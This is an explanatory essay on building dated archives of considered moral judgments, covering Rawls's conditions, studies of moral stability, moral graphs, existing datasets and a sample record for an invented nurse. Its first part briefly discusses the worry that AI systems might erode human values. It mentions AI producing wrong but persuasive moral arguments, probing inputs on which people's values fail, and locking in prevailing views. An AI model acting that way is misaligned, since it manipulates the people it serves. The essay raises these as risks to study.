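# Building time-stamped archives of considered human moral judgments

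## What a dated archive of moral judgments is for

A time-stamped archive of moral judgments contains people's views about right and wrong, along with when, why and under what conditions they made each judgment. Researchers can compare it with later moral views to see what has changed. In an invented example, a 67-year-old retired nurse in Leeds considers the question "Is it wrong for a dairy farm to take a calf from its mother on the day of its birth?" on 14 March 2026. She answers that it is not, reasoning that calves that stay with the herd catch more infections and that a day-old calf has not yet bonded with its mother.

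Someone who reads this entry in 2050, perhaps in a country that has banned the practice, can learn why a woman in 2026 approved of it. Her answer rests on two beliefs about animals, one about disease and one about bonding. If research has since shown both to be false, she and the reader may never have disagreed about what people owe to calves. If both beliefs have held up, the difference probably lies in values. The reader could not tell which from an entry that recorded only "permitted". The reader might also notice that she did not mention the cow's distress, though silence in a two-sentence answer is weak evidence of indifference. One nurse's answer cannot show what people in Leeds thought, let alone people across Britain. The archive needs many entries and a defensible way of choosing respondents to show that.

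Her answer is a moral judgment, meaning a person's view that an act, practice or principle is right, wrong, permitted or required. A considered judgment is a moral judgment that someone makes under conditions that favour good judgment, such as knowledge of the facts, calm and no personal stake. A farmer who sells the milk could give the same answer for the same reason, but that moral judgment would hardly be a considered one, because the farmer has a personal stake. A record is one archived judgment with its question, reasons, date, conditions and information about the person. A reference point is a dated body of judgments with which researchers compare later ones.

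Considered judgments matter in moral philosophy because its dominant method, which the American political philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, starts from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry describes a version in which a person begins with considered judgments and looks for general principles that would explain them and extend to new cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises one of them, and continues until they agree. That state of agreement is also called reflective equilibrium. Suppose the nurse is drawn to the principle that it is wrong to distress an animal for a product people can do without. She can reject the principle, narrow it, or change her mind about the calf.

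In the narrow version of the method, she would only tidy up her initial views. The wide version, which Rawls and most of his successors prefer, asks her to consider every plausible principle, the arguments for and against each, and any relevant psychology, economics or biology, with all her judgments open to revision. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this. Principles and theories affect the result only if they persuade her. She has to reject even an elegant theory if she cannot reconcile it with her judgments, so the result depends a good deal on which judgments she starts with.

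### What people could do with it

People are bad at telling how morality has changed. The psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert found that people consistently think their contemporaries are less kind, honest and good than people in the past. Yet in surveys that repeated the same questions over the years, people's ratings of the morality around them stayed fairly level. This finding is called the illusion of moral decline, and *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig et al., 2026) builds on it. Detecting the illusion required answers from earlier years. Those surveys cover how well people behave rather than what they believe is right, but the same applies to moral views. Anyone who wants to know how views about calves or euthanasia have changed since 2026 will do much better with answers from 2026 than with memories of that year.

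An archive could also supply starting judgments for moral inquiry that people do with AI systems. A capable system could work through far more principles and arguments than a philosopher can, which would bring wide reflective equilibrium somewhat closer, but it would still need judgments to start from. The philosopher Catherine Elgin warns that a set of beliefs may be coherent only through "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations", and she gives initial commitments a presumption in their favour, which ties the process to something outside itself. Her worry seems more serious when an AI system helps with the adjusting, because the system could easily make a person's beliefs cohere by talking them out of any judgments that didn't fit. If the person had recorded those judgments before the inquiry began, anyone could see how far their views had moved.

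Michael DePaul, another philosopher, gives the starting judgments no special weight. He thinks a person may come to accept the worldview of a Marx or a Nietzsche and rightly abandon most of what they first believed. His view is closer to Elgin's than it looks, since Elgin also allows later considerations to overturn initial commitments when there is reason to. Even if DePaul is right, a historian of such a conversion would want to know what the person believed before it.

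A more awkward problem is that reflective equilibrium starts from judgments that the person deliberating holds, and a philosopher in 2050 does not hold the nurse's judgments. The philosopher can treat the nurse's record as testimony or as an objection to answer. It can supply a starting judgment in the strict sense only if the philosopher is asking where the nurse's views, or her generation's, would have led after reflection. Whether old judgments deserve any authority beyond that is a separate dispute.

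The remaining use is to check whether AI has affected people's values. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry in *ProgressGym* that AI systems will reinforce prevailing values and so help lock in mistaken ones. If they are right, values would change too little, and only a series of dated judgments could reveal this.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, raised a different worry in two posts of December 2018, "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" and "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety". Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that are unlike their training data or chosen to fool them, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. An AI system that sincerely tries to help could put people in novel situations faster than their moral development can keep up, or offer them options that some part of their motivation cannot resist. In trying to find out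 what people most want, it could in effect be searching for inputs on which their values fail. It could also, at their own request, produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai granted that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but he expected AI to make them much worse.

One commenter under the posts asked how a value system could be wrong about itself. If the aim is to build AI that serves human values, then those values are the standard, and there is nothing else to judge them by. Dai replied that people's values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations and behave more or less at random outside it, and that it seems mistaken to treat the random part as what someone really values. He admitted that he had no formal account of this. The commenter's question is a serious objection to the hope that an archive could detect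 corruption. An archive can show that the nurse's judgment changed, but an outsider can't tell from the change whether somebody manipulated her or gave her a good argument. The objection is somewhat weaker once a dated record exists, because the nurse then has two verdicts of her own, with her reasons for each, and can ask which of them she endorses.

### Why collect now

Much of the analysis can wait, because methods for sorting reasons, translating answers and comparing verdicts will improve, but the view the nurse holds in 2026 has to be recorded then. An interviewer in 2040 could ask her what she used to think, if she is still alive, but later experience and knowledge of how things turned out may colour what she remembers, as Yakura and colleagues point out about living witnesses in general.

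*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) examines when this kind of argument works in a period when AI might drive a century's worth of change within a decade. It partly accepts the view that people should now work only on making superintelligent AI safe and leave every other problem for that AI to solve. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, searching for drug candidates by hand today achieves little. But early work makes sense when a problem arrives before the AI that could help with it, or when the opportunity to act closes first. One example is international norms on autonomous weapons, which governments are settling now and which may last. The paper also counts gathering good data as useful early work, because this lets people train helpful systems sooner. A moral archive is data of this kind, and the opportunity to collect it closes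 as people change their minds.

The same authors expect technology for shaping human preferences to come late, and they see limited value in preparing for it now beyond having a few people build up expertise. If the archive's only purpose were to detect that technology's effects, starting in 2030 might do almost as well. The case for starting in 2026 therefore depends on the more ordinary influence that Qiu and colleagues describe, which requires only chatbots that people already consult. But because people have been consulting chatbots for several years, an archive begun in 2026 would provide an early measurement rather than a clean baseline.

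The General Social Survey has tracked American opinion since 1972, but its interviewers did not ask people in the 1970s whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry. Kim and Lee (2023) explain in *AI-Augmented Surveys* that such gaps are common because a survey has room for few questions, and its designers tend to add one about a social shift after the shift has attracted public interest. By then it is too late to record how the shift began. Archive builders face the same problem, since they would have to guess in 2026 which practices people will argue about in 2050.

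### Could later systems reconstruct the views instead?

A sceptic may argue that nobody needs to interview the nurse, because people in 2026 write so much that a later system could read it all and work out what they believed. Researchers have already tried something like this for earlier periods.

*Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly people connected a given word with morality in each decade since the 1850s. The researchers start from modern experiments in which people see a word such as "smoking" and reply with whatever comes to mind, such as "unhealthy", "addiction" or "bad". For past decades, they approximate these associations from how often words occur near one another in texts of the time and how the words are used in context. A neural network then uses this material to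 produce two scores. One approximates the share of a word's associations that are moral terms, and the other compares the positive moral terms with the negative ones. Both scores had a correlation of about 0.67 with scores based on associations that people gave between 2011 and 2018, so each accounts for a little under half of the variation between words.

That is a good result for a hard problem, but it falls well short of recovering a moral judgment. The direct test uses recent answers. For earlier decades the researchers relied largely on indirect checks, such as whether countries look more morally charged at war than at peace. The word "Axis" peaks in the 1940s, as expected, and again in the 2000s, possibly because of George W. Bush's phrase "axis of evil", which referred to different countries. Even a perfect score for "calf" would not show whether people thought farmers may take a calf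 from its mother, or why. Ramezani and colleagues say that text alone cannot capture a society's moral perception, because editorial policy and genre affect what reaches print. They also say that their scores describe populations, not individuals.

Language models can at least answer whole questions. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used 866 questions drawn from 187 period texts to test how well models write as people in specified English-speaking settings between 1831 and 1930. On the tasks that involved composing a passage or a line of dialogue, the best score was 71.7, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. The models tended to caricature, for example by making female characters exaggeratedly pious, which is worrying if they are to be used as evidence of past morals. But OpenAI's GPT-4o, from summer 2024, scored only 26 on the same tasks, so the case for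 an archive should not depend on models staying bad at this.

Better models will not fill the gaps in their training data. Published writing comes disproportionately from elites, and Underwood and colleagues say that a model meant to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different test, one "very difficult indeed to construct". Such a test is difficult because nobody wrote down what those people thought. Yakura and colleagues, who ran an experiment with a model trained only on text from before 1930, likewise say that talking with such a model does not establish what people of the time believed. The internet has let far more people publish than could in 1850, so the gap for 2026 should be smaller, but it will remain because many people never post their moral views, and those who do are often arguing with someone.

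The most encouraging evidence for reconstruction comes from Kim and Lee, and it depends on the kind of data an archive would hold. They trained a model on General Social Survey answers from 1972 to 2021. The model estimates the probability that a respondent would agree with a question, based on the question's wording, the respondent's other answers and the survey year. It did well at filling in years when the survey had left a question out, including when Kim and Lee compared its estimates with other organisations' polls from those years. It performed only modestly on questions that had never been in the survey. It also gives no reasons for the answers it predicts.

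So later systems will probably be able to infer many answers that a dated archive did not collect, and its builders need not ask everything every year. Kim and Lee suggest that survey designers could save their limited space for questions whose answers a model predicts badly, which seems sensible here too. But later systems cannot produce the real answers from 2026 needed to check a reconstruction of 2026.

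No established institution appears to run an archive for this purpose, although a survey archive or social-history collection may hold something similar under another name. The General Social Survey has dated responses and careful sampling, but it exists to track opinion and mostly records choices from fixed options. The Human Record's *What Is This?* page describes a small volunteer library of values, parables, proverbs and personal testimonies.

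## Deciding which judgments to record and what each record holds

An archive could accept every moral opinion people offer, or only those formed under good conditions. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, gave a strict account of good conditions. He hoped to find reasonable principles for settling conflicts between people's interests by collecting the decisions of competent judges and looking for principles that would give the same answers case by case. A competent judge needs no more than normal intelligence and ordinary knowledge of the world, but must look for reasons on both sides and weigh other people's interests as carefully as their own. Rawls refused to define competence by the opinions a judge holds, because the judges' agreement with a principle would then not be evidence for it.

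Competent judges can still decide badly if they are afraid or do not know the facts, so Rawls also put seven conditions on the judgment itself. An archive that kept only the judgments meeting these conditions would lose a great many others.

| Rawls's condition | His reason | What a filter would remove |
|---|---|---|
| The judge faces no foreseeable consequences, such as punishment, for deciding either way | Fear gets in the way of justice | Answers from people who could lose a job or their liberty over an unpopular view |
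| The judge does not stand to gain personally | So does partiality | A dairy farmer's view on calves, or a kidney patient's view on who should get the next kidney |
| The case is an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and fairly easy one | People have had a chance to reflect on familiar problems | All hypothetical dilemmas, including most questions about future technology |
| The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side | Without the facts, a just decision is a matter of luck | Nearly all ordinary survey answers |
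| The judge feels certain | Judgments that seem right to the people who make them are more worth studying than confused ones | Hesitant answers, including early doubts about an accepted practice |
| Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way | It is unreasonable to trust a judgment that competent people dispute | Contested and minority views |
| The judge does not consciously and systematically apply ethical principles | A judgment that someone derived from a principle cannot test that principle | Answers from committed utilitarians, and perhaps from believers who follow a religious code |

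Rawls's ban on hypothetical cases would exclude much of what moral psychologists study. A strict reading would even exclude the nurse's answer about calves, because the question concerns a general practice rather than a dispute over a particular calf. An archive needs some hypothetical questions, since people in 2050 may argue about practices that do not exist yet. But Rawls's reason for the ban still has some merit, because someone who has never thought about a case may make up a view on the spot. A later reader should be able to tell that answer from a long-held one.

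The requirement that judges agree would do the most harm. Rawls says that if a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the opposite way and the rest do not know, none of their judgments counts as considered. In the nineteenth century, this rule would have excluded the judgments of slavery's opponents and, once there were enough opponents, those of its defenders too. The rule also requires judges at different times to agree, so the archive would hold only judgments that had shown no sign of changing.

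The ban on applying principles matters less. Rawls needed it because he wanted to test principles against judgments. An archive doesn't have to be used for such tests, but a later philosopher who wanted to test utilitarianism against it would need to know which answers came from utilitarians.

Rawls had dropped much of this by *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now asked only that people have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly, and he let philosophers discard judgments that people make hesitantly. *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022) lists four conditions from the book's revised edition. The person must want to reach a correct judgment, be calm and clear-headed, have nothing to gain or lose, and be either fairly confident or able to hold the same view for some time. These conditions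 don't exclude judgments about hypothetical cases or principles, and stability now means that one person keeps the same view. In 1974 Rawls added that people have considered judgments at every level of generality. An archive that follows his later view could therefore record what the nurse thinks of a broad principle about animals as well as what she thinks about calves.

### Filtering or labelling

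Several philosophers think that even the later conditions exclude too much. David Lewis held that intuitions and philosophical theories are all just opinions, and that the aim is to bring them into equilibrium. He wrote that there is no real equilibrium if a theory conflicts with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room". Joseph Raz pointed out that Rawls was trying to describe people's moral capacity, which is hard to do after discarding some of its output. A weakly held judgment will probably be given up during reflection anyway, so there is no need to exclude it beforehand. Knight adds that the filter may increase the distortion it is meant to reduce. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who is also tentatively drawn to equality and liberty. The filter would remove this person's judgments in favor of equality and liberty and leave the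 far-right ones.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt object to each of the main conditions. A strict reading of impartiality could stop people who suffer discrimination from using their own experience of it. Requiring calm would exclude anger, which can alert people to an injustice they do not yet have words for. Requiring confidence would exclude some of the most progressive judgments. When most people regarded homosexuality as a sin, for example, someone who disagreed may well have been unsure. Their last objection, which applies to any filter, is that people who start only from their firm beliefs are less likely to revise them and have less material to think with.

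Rechnitzer and Schmidt also give the case for filtering. Self-interest and agitation are common explanations of why people get things wrong, so removing judgments affected by them should make the rest more credible. A filter also saves time when an inquiry has a deadline. And one could argue that impartiality is part of what makes a judgment a moral one. Kelly and McGrath think Rawls's filter is too weak, because a person could meet all its conditions and still judge that everyone ought occasionally to kill at random. They would admit only judgments that already have some rational support. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that such a judgment would be very unlikely to survive a serious comparison with the person's other beliefs and with the arguments against it. Whoever is right, the stronger filter would be a very bad choice for an archive, because its staff would have to decide in 2026 which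 moral views are reasonable.

This debate is about reasoning, where a philosopher who leaves out a judgment can reconsider it later. But if archivists exclude a respondent in 2026, no one can recover that answer in 2050. That seems a decisive reason to store the conditions as fields and let later users do the filtering. Rechnitzer and Schmidt recommend something close to this for reasoning, which is to weigh self-interest and strong emotion during the inquiry instead of using them to exclude judgments at the start.

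The compromise works better for some conditions than for others. The question itself shows whether a case is hypothetical, and recording confidence takes one extra question. For personal stakes, the record should contain plain facts, such as whether the respondent earns money from dairy farming, rather than a label such as "impartial", because later users will disagree about what impartiality requires. The record should omit agreement with other judges, since users can calculate it from the other records and the result will change as the archive grows. Conscious use of principles is the least reliable field because it relies on people noticing how they reached a verdict. Even Rawls required that judges not use principles consciously only as far as introspection can show.

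A field can only describe conditions that somebody provided. If no respondent heard from both farmers and animal-welfare campaigners before answering, a user in 2050 who filters for judgments made after a fair hearing will find no records. The builders therefore have to pay for at least some sessions with good information and opposing speakers, such as deliberative polls. They also have to ask about stakes after respondents give their verdict, because asking earlier may change it.

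Rechnitzer and Schmidt would still exclude made-up judgments that nobody is committed to. An archive of human views should probably apply the same filter at entry, leaving out jokes and positions that someone argued only for practice.

### Reasons, confidence and second thoughts

Recording reasons conflicts with Rawls's early account. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* describes a considered judgment as a decision that, given certain facts and competing interests, a particular interest should come first. The judgment "does not provide any reasons for the decision". Rawls left it to philosophers to find the principles behind such judgments, and he thought the judgments' actual causes were irrelevant to that task. An archive still needs to include reasons, because later readers will need the nurse's reasons to interpret her verdict.

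The simplest solution is to ask for the verdict first and the reasons afterwards, and to store them separately. Anyone who wants only the verdicts can then ignore the reasons. But after a question or two, people will expect to justify themselves and may start looking for a principle before they answer. If interviewers ask a random half of the respondents for reasons, users of the archive can check whether expecting to give reasons changes verdicts.

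People should give their reasons in their own words before they see any list of categories. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used a language-model classifier to extract values from the reasons people gave in an online forum. They grouped 3,783 different expressions, some from models' answers, into 60 values. The ten most common values made up only 35% of the human mentions, so a short tick-list would have missed most of what people said. Categories are still useful for searching, but they should be stored with the coder's name and the version of the list so that later researchers can code the same words again. Two follow-up questions seem especially valuable: "What is the best point on the other side?" and "Which fact would change your mind if it turned out to be false?"

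Confidence also needs its own field. Many studies use a single scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", with "neither" in the middle. Someone who moves closer to "definitely should" may have become surer, or may now think the duty is stronger. "Neither" may mean that both options are permissible or that the person cannot decide. It is better to offer "both are permissible" and "I cannot decide" as separate verdicts, and then ask how sure the person is. The answer measures only the feeling of being sure, which Rawls called certitude, and not how well the evidence supports the judgment.

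A person reflectively endorses a judgment if they still accept it after thinking about it, its reasons and the objections. Testing this requires a second session some weeks later. The interviewer first repeats the question without showing the earlier answer, to measure stability. The interviewer then shows the first answer and its reasons, presents an objection, and asks which verdict the person now accepts and why. The earlier answer is withheld at first because people dislike moral inconsistency, so a respondent who sees it has a motive to stick to it. In research by Kreps and colleagues, people saw leaders who changed a moral stance as hypocritical. The second session should produce a new dated entry and leave the first unchanged.

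### How often people give a different answer

The repeat session is needed because many people change their answers within days. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. The participants rated each act on a seven-point scale, then again six to eight days later with the characters renamed to make the cases harder to recognise. On an average dilemma, 49% changed their rating and 14% switched sides. Those who switched moved by about 3.6 points, more than half the scale. Over the six dilemmas, 54% switched sides at least once, so the instability did not come from a few erratic participants.

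A change of mind would be harmless, even welcome, if people had found better reasons. To check this, the researchers invited the participants back for a third round, and 241 gave usable answers. Someone who has changed their mind for a reason should tend to keep the new view, but people who had changed once were more likely than others to change again. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflection predicted the changes weakly or not at all. When asked directly, 16% said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these people accounted for only about a fifth of the larger changes.

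The questions covered thinking and talking outside the study, so they would miss a person who reconsidered while rereading the dilemma. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also accept that some of the changes may be measurement error, for example because participants did not take an online task seriously. Whatever the cause, a single answer to a hard dilemma is weak evidence of a person's settled view. If 14% of an archive's original respondents have switched sides on such a dilemma by 2050, that is no more than the change seen within a week. Percentages for a whole population should be steadier if people switch in both directions about equally often.

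Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found something similar with choices between two hypothetical kidney patients. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as life years gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The researchers repeated six choices twice per session, over three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, the 404 participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were balanced.

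Some participants also relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone are not enough to tell which. An archive should prefer the early answers if participants were tired, and the late ones if they had worked out what mattered. This uncertainty is a good argument for recording participants' reasons at every session, not only the first.

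Many people drop out when a study has repeated sessions, however. Of the 1,410 people who took part in the kidney study, 1,227 passed the attention checks, but only 404 of those completed three sessions and 132 completed all five. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's two-session design kept a much larger share, with 356 of 461 recruits returning for the second round. An archive would probably do best to bring people back once, and only a random part of the sample if money is short. None of these studies covers more than a few weeks, so they do not show how much answers drift over a year.

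### The moral graph

An archive could instead record what people think matters in a situation and which of those concerns they regard as wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) call the result a moral graph. They developed this approach in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* to give AI developers a description of human values for training models.

The process begins with GPT-4 interviewing each participant in writing. The participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and says what the chatbot should consider when replying. If the participant offers a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asks what good thing the rule protects, when the participant has lived by that value, or whom they admire for it. The aim is to find out what the participant pays attention to when making such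 a choice.

GPT-4 then drafts a values card, which has a title, a one-line summary and a list of the things the person attends to. The list leaves out considerations that are merely practical. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, but only its intimacy reflects what the person cares about. The participant edits the card until satisfied with it, and the system merges cards that express the same value.

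Participants then vote on which values are wiser. GPT-4 writes short stories about fictional people who used to act on one value and now act on another. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. A value counts as wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value either captures what was important about the other or balances it with further concerns. When a majority agrees that the person became wiser, the system draws an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one for that kind of situation. The cards and arrows form the graph. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that also counts indirect support. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, D gets some credit for A's win over B.

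The researchers ran this with 500 Americans, a representative sample by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and only one small set of arrows formed a loop. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. Women who had considered an abortion most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. The researchers treat these women as experts on the question, whereas a strict reading of Rawls might exclude a woman who was facing the decision at the time.

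The most serious objection is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a "yes" may mean only that the story was convincing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and say that more work is needed on how far a good story can sway people. One check would be to show half the participants a story about the reverse change. If a majority found that change wise too, the arrow would mean very little. The interview has a milder version of this problem, because people may accept a card that describes their view more flatteringly and articulately than they did.

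A moral graph also cannot replace records of moral judgments, because it does not record whether the participants thought abortion was wrong. It is designed to move away from the verdicts people disagree on, and it gives no recommendation where a conflict remains. An archive could still use the interview questions, which seem a good way to get people to say more than slogans. It would then have to keep the full transcript and every story and vote with the finished cards, and mark which words came from GPT-4.

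### The same verdict on different grounds

People and language models can reach the same moral verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had both answer 500 short moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, which newer models have since replaced, matched the human majority's verdict 88–89% of the time, but their reasons differed more. One question was "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?", with the excuse "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people did so because it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas every model classified it as morally wrong. Across the questions about duties and excuses, people chose "irrelevant" more than any other label, while the three models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.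 When naming the moral principles at stake, people also mentioned promise-keeping much more often than the models did.

The gap between people and models is less clear than the title suggests, because the people did not agree much with one another either. The researchers measured the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one of them chose. For questions about everyday wrongdoing, overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. For questions about duties, it was 0.27 and 0.24. The study had only five human annotators, all from a broadly Central European background. The contrast between "irrelevant" and "morally wrong" is better evidence of a real difference.

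Disagreement among people is at least as important for an archive. Two respondents can give the same verdict for different reasons, and new evidence or a new argument may later change only one respondent's verdict. The study also means that builders cannot tell from human-looking verdicts whether a person wrote the answers, or whether a model can be trusted to fill in missing reasons.

### What existing collections keep

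Three well-known datasets already hold large numbers of moral judgments. Researchers built them to train or test AI systems, and the choices they made for that purpose show what an archive would have to do differently.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) describes how the Commonsense Norm Bank was built. The bank combines about 1.7 million judgments from several earlier collections and covers a very wide range of everyday situations. Its builders present it as a description of what participants thought, not as a standard. To merge the sources, they used templates to turn everything into questions and answers, which lost the original wording. They also generated paired statements, so some entries are apparently sentences that no respondent judged directly. In the version that Alizadeh and colleagues tested, each entry consists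 of a claim, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and a label, true or false.

ETHICS contains more than 130,000 scenarios about justice, duties, virtues, welfare and everyday morality, collected from online workers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Several people labelled each scenario, and the builders kept it only if enough of them agreed, for example four out of five. This rule resembles Rawls's demand for agreement, and it means the collection preserves only what these workers found obvious. That makes sense for a test that needs correct answers. ETHICS did not include people's reasons, so Machidon and colleagues recruited new annotators to supply them for the toll-booth study.

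Russo and colleagues' Moral Dilemma Dataset comes closest to an archive. It uses posts from the second half of 2024 on a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each of its 1,618 dilemmas, it records the distribution of verdicts (51,776 in all) and the reasons commenters gave. But it includes only two of the forum's five verdicts. It leaves out "everyone is at fault", "nobody is at fault" and "not enough information", even though the first two are moral judgments and the third is often the most careful answer.

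The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every post, so that language models would not recognise it from their training data, and they kept only the 7% of posts that the model never identified as coming from the forum. The dataset therefore contains rewritten posts rather than the ones the commenters judged. If the rewriting left out a detail that decided many commenters' judgments, a later reader could not tell. The full posts describe people's private lives, which is a good reason not to publish them, but an archive could keep the originals under restricted access.

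The three collections also overlap. ETHICS took its longer scenarios from the same Reddit forum, and the Norm Bank includes the everyday-morality part of ETHICS. A historian who found the same view in all three should not count it as three independent pieces of evidence.

### One completed record

The following invented record shows the format for the retired nurse in Leeds, including her second session four weeks later.

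| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and setting | 14 March 2026, at home in Leeds; interview in English; nobody else present |
| Person | Woman, 67, retired nurse |
| Question as asked | "Is it wrong for a dairy farm to take a calf from its mother on the day of its birth?" |
| Type of case | Existing general practice; no particular farm |
| Verdict | Not wrong (other options: wrong; it depends; don't know) |
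| Confidence | 80 out of 100 |
| Rationale, in her words | "They catch more infections if they stay with the herd. And at a day old it hasn't bonded with her yet." |
| Best point on the other side | "Some people would say it isn't natural." |
| Fact that would change her mind | Proof that calves are healthier when they stay with their mothers |
| Principles | Says she did not apply any |
| Earlier thought | Had heard of the practice but never discussed it |
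| Personal stake | No income or relatives in dairy farming; drinks milk daily |
| Consequences of answering | Expects none; the archive withholds her name |
| State | Says she felt calm; spent six minutes on the question |
| Information and hearing | Received no briefing; heard no speakers |
| AI use | Says she has never asked a chatbot about this |
| Categories | "Animal health", "attachment"; two coders, list version 1, 2 June 2026 |
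| Second session, asked afresh | 11 April 2026: not wrong; confidence 70 |
| Objection shown | Another respondent's: "The cow calls for her calf for days afterwards." |
| Reflective endorsement | Keeps the verdict; withdraws the reason about bonding ("I was guessing there"); says the cow's distress matters, but less than the calf's health |
| Origin | Interviewer's code, audio file and transcript for each session |

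The nurse gave the same verdict in March and April, but by April she had dropped one of her two reasons and considered the cow for the first time. A reader who looked only at the verdicts would miss these changes. Rawls's 1951 conditions would exclude the record because it concerns a general practice and she heard from neither side before answering. His later conditions would probably admit it, unless a user decides that drinking milk every day counts as a personal stake.

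## Reusing moral surveys and cross-cultural studies

An archive that opens in 2026 can start with existing material. Survey researchers have put the same moral questions to the public at intervals since the 1970s, and anthropologists have described the moral rules of small societies for much longer. Very little of this material is detailed enough to complete a record like the nurse's, because the researchers rarely asked people for their reasons or how confident they were, and almost never interviewed them again a month later. But it includes dated answers from past years, which can no longer be collected.

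The largest body of such answers comes from two linked programmes. The European Values Study (EVS) began in 1981, and the World Values Survey (WVS) grew out of it under the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart. The WVS has since surveyed over 450,000 people in 120 countries, according to King's College London's *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. Both programmes ask respondents to rate actions such as divorce, euthanasia, homosexuality and taking a bribe on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). The numbers in between have no labels, so the meaning of a 5 is ambiguous.

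The US General Social Survey comes closer to asking for a moral judgment. Since 1973 it has included a question on whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are "always wrong", "almost always wrong", "wrong only sometimes" or "not wrong at all". The psychologist Shalom Schwartz measured values instead. In his original questionnaire, people rate how important things like equality or obedience are as guiding principles in their lives. Two people who rate obedience equally highly may still disagree about whether a soldier should refuse an order, so these ratings are better as background to moral judgments than as a substitute.

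Some studies are narrower. In the Moral Machine, an online game that MIT researchers launched in 2016, visitors decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. It collected about 40 million choices in two years, all about hypothetical cases, which Rawls's 1951 conditions exclude. The PhilPapers surveys, run by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, recorded professional philosophers' views in 2009 and 2020.

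The main resource for societies that pollsters seldom reach is the Human Relations Area Files, a collection of anthropologists' descriptions that its staff index paragraph by paragraph. Oliver Curry and colleagues used it in 2019 to study 60 societies. They looked for passages on seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property, and noted whether people in the society considered the behaviour good or bad. People considered it good in 961 of 962 cases.

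| Study | Dates and size | Form of the answers | Reasons recorded? | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Seven waves from 1981 to 2022, with an eighth under way; usually at least 1,000 people per country | Moral items on a scale from 1 to 10 | No | Free for non-commercial use |
| European Values Study | 1981, 1990, 1999, 2008, 2017 and 2026; 59,438 people in 36 countries in the 2017 wave | Same scale for the shared items | No | Free from GESIS, a German social-science archive |
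| General Social Survey | Since 1972; more than 70,000 Americans | Mostly fixed options | Rarely | Free download |
| Schwartz's value surveys | Since 1988, in more than 60 countries; a short version in the European Social Survey since 2002 | Ratings of values, or of how far one resembles a described person | No | European Social Survey data free for non-commercial use |
| Moral Machine | From 2016; about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories | Choice between two groups of victims | No | Open data |
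| PhilPapers surveys | 931 philosophers and 30 main questions in 2009; 1,785 and 100 in 2020 | "Accept" or "lean toward" a named position | No | Results free online; named answers only where the philosopher agreed |
| Curry and colleagues | Published in 2019; 60 societies, about 600 sources | Coders' reading of ethnographic passages | Only where the ethnographer gave them | Published with the article |
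| Human Relations Area Files | Since 1949; more than 300 cultures | Ethnographers' own text | Sometimes, in the ethnographer's words | Paid membership, mostly through universities |

Only the last two rows contain much reasoning, and it is second-hand. An ethnographer who wrote that the people of an island admire generosity may have talked to only three of them. Readers can't tell from the passage how many islanders disagreed, or be sure what period it describes, because a book published in 1950 may describe fieldwork from the 1920s or customs that old people remembered. An archive should store such passages as testimony about a society, with the ethnographer's name and the dates of the fieldwork, and not count them as anyone's moral judgment.

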